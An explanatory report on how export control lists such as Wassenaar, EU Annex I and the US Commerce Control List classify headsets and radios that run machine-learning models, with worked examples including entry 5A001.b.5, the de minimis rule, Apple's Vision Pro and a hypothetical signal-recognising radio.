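# Can export control lists track AI built into ordinary equipment?

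## How does an export control list decide what needs a licence?

Export controls are laws that require people and companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from countries and groups they distrust. Much of what these laws cover is *dual-use items*, which are products, programs or know-how with both civilian and military or security uses, such as machine tools, lasers, radio receivers and encryption software. Each government that licenses such trade publishes a *control list*, which identifies the items mostly by technical features such as speed, frequency or accuracy. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, only about 3% of the goods the Union sold abroad, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts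 to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

Export control lists were developed for hardware whose abilities were fixed at the factory. A headset or handheld radio can now contain a machine-learning model, a program that gets its abilities from training on examples, and the maker can replace that model after the sale. Whether a list of technical features can keep up with such products depends on how entries are added and how exporters apply them.

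### From Vienna to the national list

Most entries begin in an international group that cannot make law. The *Wassenaar Arrangement*, which dates from 1996, has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia, India and most of the EU, but not China. They agree a common control list for conventional arms and dual-use items, which each state then enacts in its own law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) do the same in their own fields.

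Changes to a control list can take most of a year to become law after countries agree on them. In December 2025, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, among others, and removed some underwater vision systems they no longer considered militarily significant, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Nine months later, the European Commission wrote these decisions into a new EU list, which the Council and Parliament had two months to examine, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. The new list appeared on 19 November 2026 and took effect the next day, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a customs-software firm. Britain's amendments were due to take effect on 1 December, according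 to the official announcement reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The EU list is Annex I of the Union's dual-use regulation, and it binds every member state directly. Since November 2025 it has had a "500 series" for items on which the international groups reached no agreement, as described in Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* explains that Russia can block additions at one of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

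In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Congress gave the President the power to control exports. The President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and maintains the Commerce Control List. Each entry on that list has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

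### Reading one entry

The code 5A001.b.5 covers a kind of radio receiver, and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read it. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The letter gives the product group: A for equipment, B for test and production gear, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The three digits after the letter indicate the main reason for control. Numbers from 000 to 099 mean national security and 100 to 199 missile technology, while those in the 990s mostly mark controls that the United States imposes alone, chiefly against terrorism. The EU uses nearly the same numbering, so a German exporter finds the same receiver under 5A001 in Annex I.

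The full wording is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. In plain words, paragraph b.5 covers a digitally controlled radio receiver that

- has more than 1,000 channels,
- changes channel in less than a thousandth of a second,
- searches part of the radio spectrum automatically, and
- identifies the signals it receives or the type of transmitter that sent them.

The paragraph covers a receiver only if it meets all four conditions. A receiver with 900 channels is not covered, however fast it switches between them, and neither is a fast scanner that leaves identification to the operator. A note also excludes radio equipment specially designed for civil cellular networks. An engineer can measure the number of channels and the switching time on a test bench, but scanning and identification are functions that software largely provides in a modern radio.

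Whether an item that meets the description needs a licence also depends on where it is going. The entry lists its reasons for control, in this case national security and anti-terrorism, and each reason has a column in the Commerce Country Chart. The chart has a row for every country, and an X in a country's row under one of those columns means that the exporter needs a licence to ship the item there. In a hypothetical example from BIS, an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad in the item's national security column but not in its anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exporter then looks for a *licence exception*, a standing permission that replaces the individual licence. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this item, so the exporter checks another exception that the entry allows.

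The receiver in paragraph b.5 falls under a stricter national security column than most other items in 5A001, and neither of those two exceptions is available for it. A receiver that misses one of the four conditions and matches no other paragraph usually drops to 5A991, a residual telecommunications entry with anti-terrorism controls only, or to *EAR99*, the label for goods under US jurisdiction that no entry describes. It can then be exported to most destinations without a licence.

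The EU requires an authorisation to export anything in Annex I from the Union, and it has no country chart. General authorisations, which each cover a whole class of exports, remove much of the burden on trade with close partners.

### Equipment, software and technology

Controls on the receiver alone would achieve little if its maker could freely export the program that runs it or the drawings needed to build it. The lists therefore have software and technology entries that refer back to the equipment. Entry 5D001 covers software "specially designed" or modified for the development, production or use of 5A001 equipment, and also software that provides the controlled functions. Entry 5E001 covers the related *technology*, which means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint, a formula or an engineer's help over the telephone.

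Two legal tests decide how far these extra layers reach. The first, *specially designed*, covers parts and programs tied closely enough to a listed item to share its controls. The American version, in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, works by catch and release. It catches an item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed product. It then releases several groups of parts and programs. A battery pack is released if it has the same function, performance and fit as one already used in an uncontrolled radio in production. So is a component that its developer made for general purposes, with no particular product in mind. The developer's knowledge and intent at the time can therefore matter as much as the object itself, and the exporter needs old design records to prove them. The EU list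 uses the same phrase without a general definition, and Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that some states read it more strictly than others.

*Required technology* is the narrower test for know-how. It covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. That would include the method for switching channels in under a millisecond, but not instructions for moulding the receiver's plastic case. Know-how that meets this test stays under control even when someone applies it to an uncontrolled product, according to the general notes to Annex I in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

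Those notes also cover controlled parts inside uncontrolled machines. The exporter needs a licence if the part is the machine's principal element and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes, a judgement that depends on quantity, value and know-how. In the EU, a minor controlled part does not normally bring the whole product under control. Encryption is an exception, since exporters must check security functions against the list's entries for those functions, even when they are only components of something else.

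### Exemptions, catch-alls and deemed exports

Some software and know-how is exempt from control because anyone can already get it. Notes to the EU control list exempt technology and software "in the public domain", which means made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyrighted material can still qualify. The notes also exempt basic scientific research. Software sold in shops to the general public for buyers to install themselves is exempt too, with encryption the main exception. BIS reaches a similar result by placing most published technology and software outside the EAR. Because the exemption depends on publication, a dangerous program on an open website can be free of list controls while a less dangerous one in a company's private files is not.

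An item that appears on no list can still need a licence because of who will use it or for what, largely regardless of its technical specifications. This is called a *catch-all control*. In the EU, it applies to unlisted items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that could deliver them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Exporters normally need a licence when an authority informs them of such a use or they already know of it. Some governments require a licence on weaker evidence. In the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium, exporters need an authorisation once they have "grounds for suspecting" such a use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

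American law also covers some transfers within the country. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign national in the United States. If a laboratory in Texas lets an engineer from abroad study the receiver's controlled source code, it may need the same licence as if it had sent the code to the engineer's home country. The rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign nationals. It also does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, so the engineer may use the finished program without such a licence. BIS (2016) set the current definitions of "export" and "release". The EU has no general equivalent to the deemed export rule.

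### Who classifies, and what customs can see

Exporters normally classify their own products by comparing the specifications with the list entries, and they bear the penalty for a mistake. A new radio can go on sale without an official inspecting it or assigning it a code, although BIS will classify an item on request. The responsibility for classifying items also falls on people who have never thought of themselves as exporters. Brockmann points out that some companies and researchers may not realise that the algorithms, data or models they share could be covered by a control list.

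With physical goods, the authorities at least get a second chance to check. A customs officer can open a crate, compare its contents with the declaration and hold back a shipment that looks wrong. The officer cannot tell from the outside how fast a receiver changes channel or which software version it runs, and in practice depends heavily on the exporter's description. Even so, there is a crate to inspect, and the shipment has a date and a named consignee.

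Software and technology usually cross borders as *intangible transfers*, such as an email, a shared folder or a login to a server in another country. The law treats these as exports, but they pass through no customs post, and US rules do not require the electronic declaration that accompanies many physical shipments. Enforcement relies on audits and digital forensics after the event, as SIPRI describes, and on companies' own access controls. Since 2016, BIS has not counted sending unclassified software or technology under end-to-end encryption as an export, provided that the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo. The licensing question then arises when someone at the receiving end can read it.

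### Weights, training and inference

Machine learning adds a kind of file that the lists' drafters did not have in mind. A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed plan of its calculations, and *model weights*, which are the learned numbers used in those calculations. A single unit in the model takes inputs such as x₁ and x₂, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, and passes the result through a simple function to the next unit. To train a model to recognise transmitters, engineers might run labelled radio recordings through it, measure the error L between its answers and the labels, and replace each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η controls the step size. This moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating the process many times over a large data set takes a lot of computing and often a data centre.

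*Inference* is the use of a trained model, with its weights held fixed, on new input. Each answer needs far less computing than training does. A model with one million eight-bit weights takes up one megabyte, small enough for a headset. Engineers call it *on-device inference* when the product itself runs the model, without a data centre. If the maker changes the weights, the same chip and antenna can recognise different things.

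According to Brockmann, an AI model may come under a control list as software or as technology, and most basic learning algorithms are too general to count as "required" for anything in particular. The specific ability is in the finished weights. Suppose a maker sells a receiver with thousands of channels, fast switching and automatic scanning, but no means of identifying what it hears. Paragraph b.5 does not cover the receiver when it ships. A year later, the maker sends out an update of about a megabyte, with weights trained to recognise types of transmitter. The update is a separate export that the maker has to classify, but the receiver is already abroad, and the authorities may hear of the change only if the maker tells them. A list entry describes an item as it is when it leaves the country, while a learned capability depends on software that can change after the sale, so it is unclear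 whether governments can use lists to control such capabilities.

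## What can machine learning do inside a headset or a radio?

Small models like the one in that hypothetical receiver update already run on headphones, glasses and radios. Most published examples are research prototypes built from parts anyone can buy and designed for civilian uses. Armies, police forces and intelligence services also have uses for the same functions.

### Following one voice in a crowd

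Noise-cancelling headphones can muffle nearly everything around the wearer, but letting a single voice back in is much harder. In 2024 a team at the University of Washington demonstrated a headset that can do this. The wearer taps a button and looks at someone for three to five seconds. That person's voice reaches the microphones on both ears at the same moment, which distinguishes it from voices off to the side, and a small on-board computer learns its characteristics. The headphones then play only that voice, even after the wearer turns away. On average, 21 testers rated the voice's clarity nearly twice as high as that of unfiltered sound. The prototype could follow only one speaker, and it could not learn a new speaker's voice while another loud voice came from the same direction.

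The same laboratory later built a system that needs no button, described in *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (Hu, Itani and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the wearer's own speech and uses the fact that people in a conversation take turns and seldom talk over each other to work out which voices belong to the wearer's conversation. It then suppresses the rest. Listeners notice even a short delay, so a small model on a low-power board processes the sound every 12.5 milliseconds and takes 8.9 milliseconds to do it. A larger model runs once a second on a separate Apple M2 chip and gives the small one a summary of who has been talking with whom. On recordings unlike the training data, including 6.8 hours from 11 participants, the system picked the right partner in 80 to 92% of turns and an outsider in about 2%.

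Translation takes more computing. In *Spatial Speech Translation*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) fitted microphones to ordinary Sony headphones and connected them to an M2 chip. Their software divides the space around the wearer into 36 slices of ten degrees, searches each slice for a voice, and translates every voice it finds from French, German or Spanish into English. The English imitates each speaker's voice and seems to come from that speaker's direction. Twenty-nine listeners rated how well the translation preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The system scored about 3.3, while an existing translation model given the unseparated mixture of voices scored 1.15. The test used two loudspeakers playing recorded French, which is easier to handle than a busy café.

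Travellers and people with hearing loss are the obvious users. Hu and colleagues assume that the wearer is taking part in the conversation, and they call eavesdropping "a non-goal". That assumption holds for their system because it uses the wearer's own speech to find its target. But the 2024 headset only needs the wearer to look at somebody for a few seconds, and the translator handles every voice within range, whether or not anyone is addressing the wearer. A soldier at a checkpoint or an informer in a bar could use either to listen to strangers' conversations. The range is modest, though. Chen and colleagues tested distance with loudspeakers between 0.75 and 2.5 metres away, and better software cannot recover a voice that the microphones never picked up.

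### Recognising people through glasses

Face recognition software converts an image of a face into a list of numbers, a *faceprint*, and reports a match if it is close enough to a stored one. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* described such a system, NameTag, inside the phone app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. Three models had already reached users' phones. One detects faces in what the camera sees, another crops them, and a third turns them into faceprints. If Meta had activated NameTag, the phone would have checked each face against a stored database, alerted the wearer to a match, and saved unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of WIRED's analysis. Meta never activated the feature for users, so the episode is better evidence of how such a capability can arrive than of how well it works.

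Wearers might like face recognition to remind them of the names of people they have met. Police forces and armies want it for identifying strangers, and some of them buy from the same supplier as Meta. According to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, Meta licensed software for a test version of its app from Rank One Computing, which gets roughly 80% of its revenue from government clients. The licence allows up to 10 million stored faces. Rank One had also developed long-range recognition for US Special Operations Command, and said it could identify a face from up to a kilometre away. Glasses with a tiny wide-angle camera could hardly match that distance, whatever software they ran.

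Covering the face does not always prevent recognition. Some systems can recognise people by clothing, body shape, posture and gait (*MIRAGE*, 2026).

### Identifying radio signals

A transmitter sends data by varying a radio wave in a particular pattern, called the signal's *modulation*. An unfamiliar signal's modulation is a clue to what kind of equipment sent it. *Automatic modulation classification* means identifying this pattern without advance information about the signal. The input is a stream of number pairs, called I/Q samples, that record the incoming wave's strength and phase at each instant. The output is a label, such as a standard modulation type.

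For older classifiers, engineers chose the measurements that distinguish one signal from another and programmed a test for each. A neural network can instead work from the raw signal. *Drone classification from RF fingerprints using deep residual nets* (2020) applied this approach to drones' radio signals. Adding a new type of drone to a learned classifier mainly means collecting labelled recordings and retraining, rather than devising new tests by hand.

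Learned classifiers have identified radio signals accurately for some years. *Classification of Radio Signals and HF Transmission Modes with Deep Learning* (2019) reported up to 98% accuracy at distinguishing 18 kinds of shortwave transmission. *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR* (Padhya, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.48% on a software-defined radio, in which programs do much of the work that circuits once did. These percentages depend heavily on which signals are tested and how noisy they are, so they do not show that the older network was better. Measuring the advantage over hand-built methods would require testing both on the same recordings. Speed is less of a problem. The main classifier in *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026) took 0.138 milliseconds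 per decision, although only in simulation.

A civilian radio can use this ability to find free frequencies in a crowded band, and a regulator can use it to look for illegal transmitters. Military units use it to work out who is transmitting nearby and what to jam. The survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (2026) lists both spectrum monitoring and electronic warfare as applications that need fast answers. *Edge-Efficient Transformer for End-to-End RF Spectrum Monitoring* (2026) presents a family of models in four sizes, the smallest for simple connected devices. The models classify modulation and also detect hidden signals that leak sensitive data, a task the paper links to defence and surveillance.

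### Replacing part of the receiver

Machine learning can also improve reception. Radio signals get distorted on the way to the receiver, for example by reflections off buildings, so a 5G transmitter includes *pilots*, symbols that the receiver already knows. If the transmitter sends a pilot p and the receiver gets y = h·p + noise, the receiver can estimate the distortion h as y/p. It then estimates the distortion between pilots and uses all these estimates to correct the data. *NeuromorphicRx* (2025) describes these conventional steps.

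A *neural receiver* does most of this with a single trained network. It takes in the received signal and rough estimates of h, and outputs a number for how likely each transmitted bit is to be a 1 rather than a 0. The receiver in *Design of a Standard-Compliant Real-Time Neural Receiver for 5G NR* (Wiesmayr, Cammerer and colleagues, 2024) runs in under a millisecond, fast enough for a working 5G network. The designers had to shrink the network to reach that speed, and the smaller version needs less than 0.7 decibels more signal power, or at most about 17%, to match the larger one.

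Wiesmayr and colleagues ran their receiver on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, so the design suits a base station better than a handheld radio. Phone companies want receivers like this to separate several users who transmit at once on the same frequencies. A military radio also has to separate a wanted signal from interference when an enemy jams it, but this receiver is designed for mobile networks, and a jammer behaves differently from a neighbouring phone.

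### Making a model small enough

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes, which a modern phone can hold. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model needs 6 gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
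| Oh and colleagues' sound separator | 0.5 million | 1 MB | 0.25 MB |
| Chen and colleagues' translator, all parts | about 176 million | 352 MB | 88 MB |
| Meta's speech translation model | about 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| Hypothetical phone model | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |

The table covers storage only. A running model also needs memory for its intermediate results.

One way to save space is to use fewer parameters. *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* (Oh, Itani and colleagues, 2026) describes Aurchestra, the sound separator in the table. It was trained on 20 kinds of sound, such as sirens, speech and birdsong, and a wearer can turn each one up or down separately. The network has five output channels instead of 20, since few kinds of sound occur at once, and it leaves out attention, a mechanism common in large models that uses a lot of memory. Aurchestra has less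 than half the parameters of the previous real-time system, but it improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 12.0 decibels, compared with 7.3 for the earlier system. On a chip meant for hearing aids, it processes each 6 milliseconds of sound in 5.23 milliseconds and uses 56 milliwatts. Someone with suitable recordings could presumably train the same design to pick out drones or vehicle engines.

*Quantisation* saves space by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the engineer chooses a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.237 becomes 5, and the device later reads it as 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Rounding adds a small error to every weight, which can make the model less accurate. Whole-number arithmetic also saves power, and the chips that fit in hearing aids depend on it. Even so, in *Wireless Hearables With Programmable Speech AI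 Accelerators* (2025), transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, needed more time and memory than the hardware could provide.

*Distillation* means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 33 billion parameters scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A model of the same size that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1 scored 62%. Part of that gain requires more computing per question, because the distilled model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

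### How quickly capability reaches consumers

In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison covered models with up to 40 billion parameters, a size whose weights take up 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

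More recently, in May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Some of these open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. The four-month lag therefore applies to anyone with enough hardware, including a foreign government, while the longer lag applies to someone with one gaming card.

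The evidence for phones is weaker. The investor Tunguz calculated that a version of Google's Gemma 4 small enough for a phone matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. One coding test is weak evidence of how well a model translates or recognizes images, and short programming problems are among the easier things to train a small model for.

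Running a model on a headset is harder still, because a gaming card draws several hundred watts, thousands of times more than Aurchestra uses on its hearing-aid chip. For general assistants that converse and reason, the gap between what a data centre and an earbud can run remains wide. But separating voices or classifying signals never needed a data centre once training was over, so these lags are a poor guide to when such functions will reach ordinary equipment.

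### What an inspector can see

The Sony headphones in the translation experiment look almost the same as a store-bought pair, apart from the added microphones and a cable. In a commercial product, the microphones would be inside the case, and two units with different model weights would look identical.

Opening the device may not help either. Manufacturers often encrypt *firmware*, the software stored in the device, to prevent copying and tampering, so an inspector who reads out the memory may get only scrambled data. Even if the model's weights are readable, they are a long list of numbers. To learn what they do, the inspector would have to run the model on the right kinds of input, which requires some idea of what to look for. WIRED had an easier job with NameTag because anyone can download a phone app, and this one contained libraries named for face recognition.

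A device's function can also change after the sale. Meta added the core parts of NameTag to its app as early as January 2026, and routine updates delivered them to owners of its glasses. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), Meta removed the system on 5 June, a day after WIRED's report, but denied that the timing was related. Radios can change in the same way. *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements* (2026) describes retraining a neural receiver on 7,500 short slots of recorded 5G traffic to suit local conditions.

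Finally, the model may not be in the device. Hu and colleagues put the delay for sending sound to a phone over Bluetooth at 10 to 30 milliseconds, and to a server over the internet at 100 to 200. Both are too slow for filtering a live voice, so that has to happen on the headset. Translation can tolerate a longer delay. When Chen and colleagues let ten listeners choose between different delays, half preferred about three seconds, because shorter ones caused more mistakes. An extra 0.2 seconds would hardly matter, so a server could do the translating for a headset with a very basic chip. NameTag's three models were on the owner's phone, so an inspector who took the glasses apart would have found none of them.

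## How would today's lists classify a headset or radio that runs machine learning?

Control lists have no entry for an AI headset or a smart radio. To classify one, an exporter compares it with existing entries, such as those for thermal sensors, encryption and fast-switching receivers. The exporter also has to work out whether a listed part or program inside the product affects how the whole product is classified.

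### Listed parts inside unlisted products

The principal-element rule described earlier is General Note 2 in the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025). It is meant to stop exporters from avoiding a control by building a listed part into something else. The EU left the general notes unchanged when it aligned its list with the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2024 list, according to its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Britain has kept nearly the same wording since leaving the EU.

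Suppose a company sells a €3,500 headset with a listed €150 thermal sensor soldered to the main board. The sensor is a small share of the value and hard to remove in working order, so it probably does not trigger a licence requirement for the headset. A €900 headset that is little more than a mount for a listed €700 thermal camera probably does need a licence. The principal-element note sets no percentage for separating such cases, so exporters of products in between have to make a judgement or ask their national authority. The EU has written a simpler rule for one list of goods in its sanctions on Belarus, where the Council of the EU (2025) switched the note off and exempted unlisted products that contain parts on that list.

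Model weights fit the note badly because it is about goods and their components, and it is not obvious that a file of weights is a component. The model may still be the main reason people buy a device, and copying the file is easier than unsoldering a sensor.

American rules start from the finished product. For example, putting a radiation-hardened chip into an ordinary radio does not by itself move the radio into the entry for radiation-hardened equipment, according to a note in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. The "specially designed" test works from a listed product to its parts and programs. It applies only where an entry uses the phrase, according to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014).

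A product does not become "specially designed" for a listed purpose just because somebody could use it that way. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically, and an opener, like a remote detonator, sends a coded signal that triggers an action at a distance. But its range is short and its coding is simple, so it lacks the properties that make a detonator work. Equipment with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify as specially designed. By the same reasoning, headphones that help the wearer follow a conversation are not specially designed for spying, even though a spy could use them.

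### American parts in foreign products

A product made outside the United States can still come under US law because of the American parts in it. The *de minimis rule* sets the limit. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product is outside the EAR if its controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. For a small group of countries under US embargo or terrorism controls, the limit is 10%. The calculation is

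share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the product) × 100.

American content counts toward the American share of a product only if it would need a BIS licence to go to the same country as the product, so the share can vary by destination. Licence requirements that depend on the particular buyer or use are ignored. The American parts are valued at the market price where the company makes the product, and the product is valued at the market price where it is sold.

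Suppose a Finnish company sells a radio for $2,000. It contains a $300 American signal-processing board that would need a licence to reach the customer's country, and $500 worth of ordinary American parts that would not. Only the board counts towards the 25% limit, and its share is 300 ÷ 2,000, or 15%, so BIS does not control the sale, although Finland may. If the customer is in Cuba, the limit is 10%. The ordinary parts also count, because the US embargo on Cuba requires a licence for nearly everything, so the share rises to 800 ÷ 2,000, or 40%.

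The rule is based on price, and a program that changes what a radio can do may cost very little. If the Finnish company pays an American supplier $40 per radio for a learned signal classifier, that is 2% of the radio's price. But the rule covers American software sold with a foreign product only if the software is EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter has to assess any other software separately. American software supplied separately from the product never qualifies, so an update that customers download a year later is subject to the EAR however little it costs. The update may not need a licence, but the supplier has to check.

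Some kinds of American content make a foreign item subject to the EAR in any amount. One example is controlled American encryption technology that a foreign company incorporates into encryption technology it develops.

### Two ways out of the encryption entries

Most products that connect to a network initially fall under an encryption entry. Paragraph a of 5A002 covers products that encrypt data for confidentiality with a shared secret key longer than 56 bits, and ordinary phones and web browsers use 128 or 256. Two exemptions then remove most consumer products from that entry.

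The *mass-market exemption* depends mainly on how a product is sold. The eCFR sets out four conditions:

- the public can buy the product from stock, without restriction, in a shop, by post, by telephone or online,
- the user cannot easily change the encryption,
- the user can install the product without much help from the supplier, and
- the maker will give the authorities the details if they ask.

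The product must also be of possible interest to a wide range of people or businesses, and they must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. BIS can consider the price, the skill needed to use the product and its typical customers. For some products, the maker must send BIS a report or a request for classification. A product that meets the requirements moves from 5A002 to 5A992.c, which has only anti-terrorism controls, and can go to most countries without a licence.

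The other exemption, formerly a separate note and now part of 5A002.a, depends on a product's primary function. 5A002.a covers products whose primary function is information security, digital communication or networking, or storing and processing information. It covers other products only if the encryption supports a secondary function and the component that performs that function would be on the list by itself. One of the eCFR's examples is an exercise bike with a built-in web browser. The bike is not covered because browsing is secondary to exercise and the browser, a mass-market product, would not be covered by itself. A car with a built-in mass-market phone is not covered for the same reason.

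Machine learning could make the main-function exemption harder to claim. Sunglasses with a Bluetooth speaker still function mainly as sunglasses. If they also have a camera and an assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees, an official could reasonably decide that processing information has become a primary function. The maker would then need the mass-market exemption, which is easy to claim for glasses sold in shops but harder for specialised equipment sold by contract.

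### Apple's Vision Pro

Apple publishes classifications for its whole product range. The Vision Pro, a computer worn over the eyes that mixes digital images with live video of the room, is under 5A992.c. Its operating system, visionOS, is under the matching software entry, 5D992.c. The route to that label is short:

1. The headset encrypts data with long keys, so it starts under 5A002.
2. It is a computer and it communicates, so the main-function exemption does not help.
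3. Anyone can buy one in a shop, the user cannot easily change its encryption, and it needs no special installation, so the mass-market exemption applies.

None of these steps involves the learned models that follow the wearer's hands and eyes. Apple's software labels show the same pattern. FaceTime, which encrypts video calls, is under 5D992.c. The Photos app, which can sort a user's pictures by the people in them, has the less restrictive label, EAR99. AirPods are also EAR99. Apple gives no reason, but it is probably because 5A002 excludes products whose encryption only protects a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth.

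Apple's table covers all models and versions of each product family, so a software update with new AI features does not add a new line. Apple does not guarantee that the classifications are accurate, and anyone who relies on them does so at their own risk. It also says all its products are mass-market and outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, which means the headset is not on the EU list either.

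The exporter still has to check the entries for computers. These use a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and Apple puts all its computers below 15 on this scale. The formula is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …,

where R is each processor's peak rate of arithmetic in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for processors that work on whole rows of numbers at once and 0.3 for others. Only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more counts. Neural networks in small devices mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so an AI accelerator that handles only short numbers scores zero, however fast it is. Newer thresholds for AI chips do count short numbers, and a mass-market product that reached them would move to the stricter paragraph 5A992.z.

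Some changes to the hardware or to how Apple sells the headset would affect its classification more than a better model would. Thermal and night-vision sensors have their own entries, 6A002 for detectors and 6A003 for cameras that contain them. The mass-market exemption would not release the headset from those entries, because it applies only to the encryption entries. The most capable night-vision equipment, such as rifle sights with third-generation image intensifiers, is on the State Department's munitions list instead of BIS's list. If Apple built a version of the headset for one army and sold it only by contract, that version would lose the mass-market exemption even if its electronics were the same as in the retail version.

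Machine-learning software can do part of a night-vision sensor's job without triggering the sensor entries. Phones already use neural networks to brighten and clean up photos that ordinary cameras take in near darkness. A headset could do the same with live video and keep its classification, since 6A002 and 6A003 describe detectors and cameras. It would not work in complete darkness, where an ordinary camera receives no light, but in dim conditions it could come closer to the performance of a night-vision sensor.

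Some AI features could still change the classification. Paragraph b.6 of 5A001 covers equipment that compresses speech to less than 700 bits per second, a rate useful on weak or jammed radio links. A learned speech coder that crossed this line would put the headset under a national security entry, although the hardware would be unchanged. An American entry, 5A980, covers devices "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, including spoken ones, and requires a licence for every destination. A headset that helps its owner hear a dinner companion is clearly outside this entry. One designed to pick out and record distant strangers' voices might be inside it, even with the same microphones and a similar network, because the entry depends on what the device is mainly good for. The maker's design choices and advertising would probably be the best evidence of that.

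Live translation and face recognition would not cause either problem. A Vision Pro that identified everyone in the room by face would still meet the description in 5A992.c.

### A radio that recognises signals

The example here is a hypothetical five-watt, software-defined handheld radio that spectrum regulators and amateur operators can buy. It covers 30 to 512 MHz in 25 kHz steps, or 19,280 channels. It changes channel in half a millisecond, scans automatically and has a single antenna. One learned model labels the signals it picks up, and another suppresses interference by 18 decibels. The radio has no encryption, but it hops between frequencies across a 2 MHz band to make interception harder, following codes fixed at the factory.

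| Function | Entry | Main thresholds | The radio | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying signals | 5A001.b.5 | Over 1,000 channels; switching in under 1 ms; scanning; identification | 19,280 channels; 0.5 ms; has both functions | Yes |
| Frequency hopping | 5A001.b.3 | Over 1 watt, and either codes the user can program or a hopping band at least 100 times the channel width | 5 watts; fixed codes; 80 times | No |
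| Choosing frequencies and data rates automatically | 5A001.b.2 | Also needs an amplifier of at least 250 watts at these frequencies | 5 watts | No |
| Direction finding | 5A001.e | Bandwidth of at least 10 MHz; bearings on signals shorter than 1 ms | No bearings | No |
| Suppressing interference | 5A991.b.7.d | Over 15 dB, between 1.5 and 87.5 MHz | 18 dB | Yes, anti-terrorism controls only |
| Encryption | 5A002.a | Key longer than 56 bits | None | No |

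The radio's export classification depends on its signal classifier, because paragraph b.5 requires all four features, including signal identification. Without that feature, the radio would match only 5A991 instead of falling under the strictest national security column. When BIS changed its drone rules in January 2026, it said in the Federal Register that drones under this column could be exported without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The radio is also on the *Sensitive List*, a shorter set of items that Wassenaar members watch more closely, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774*.

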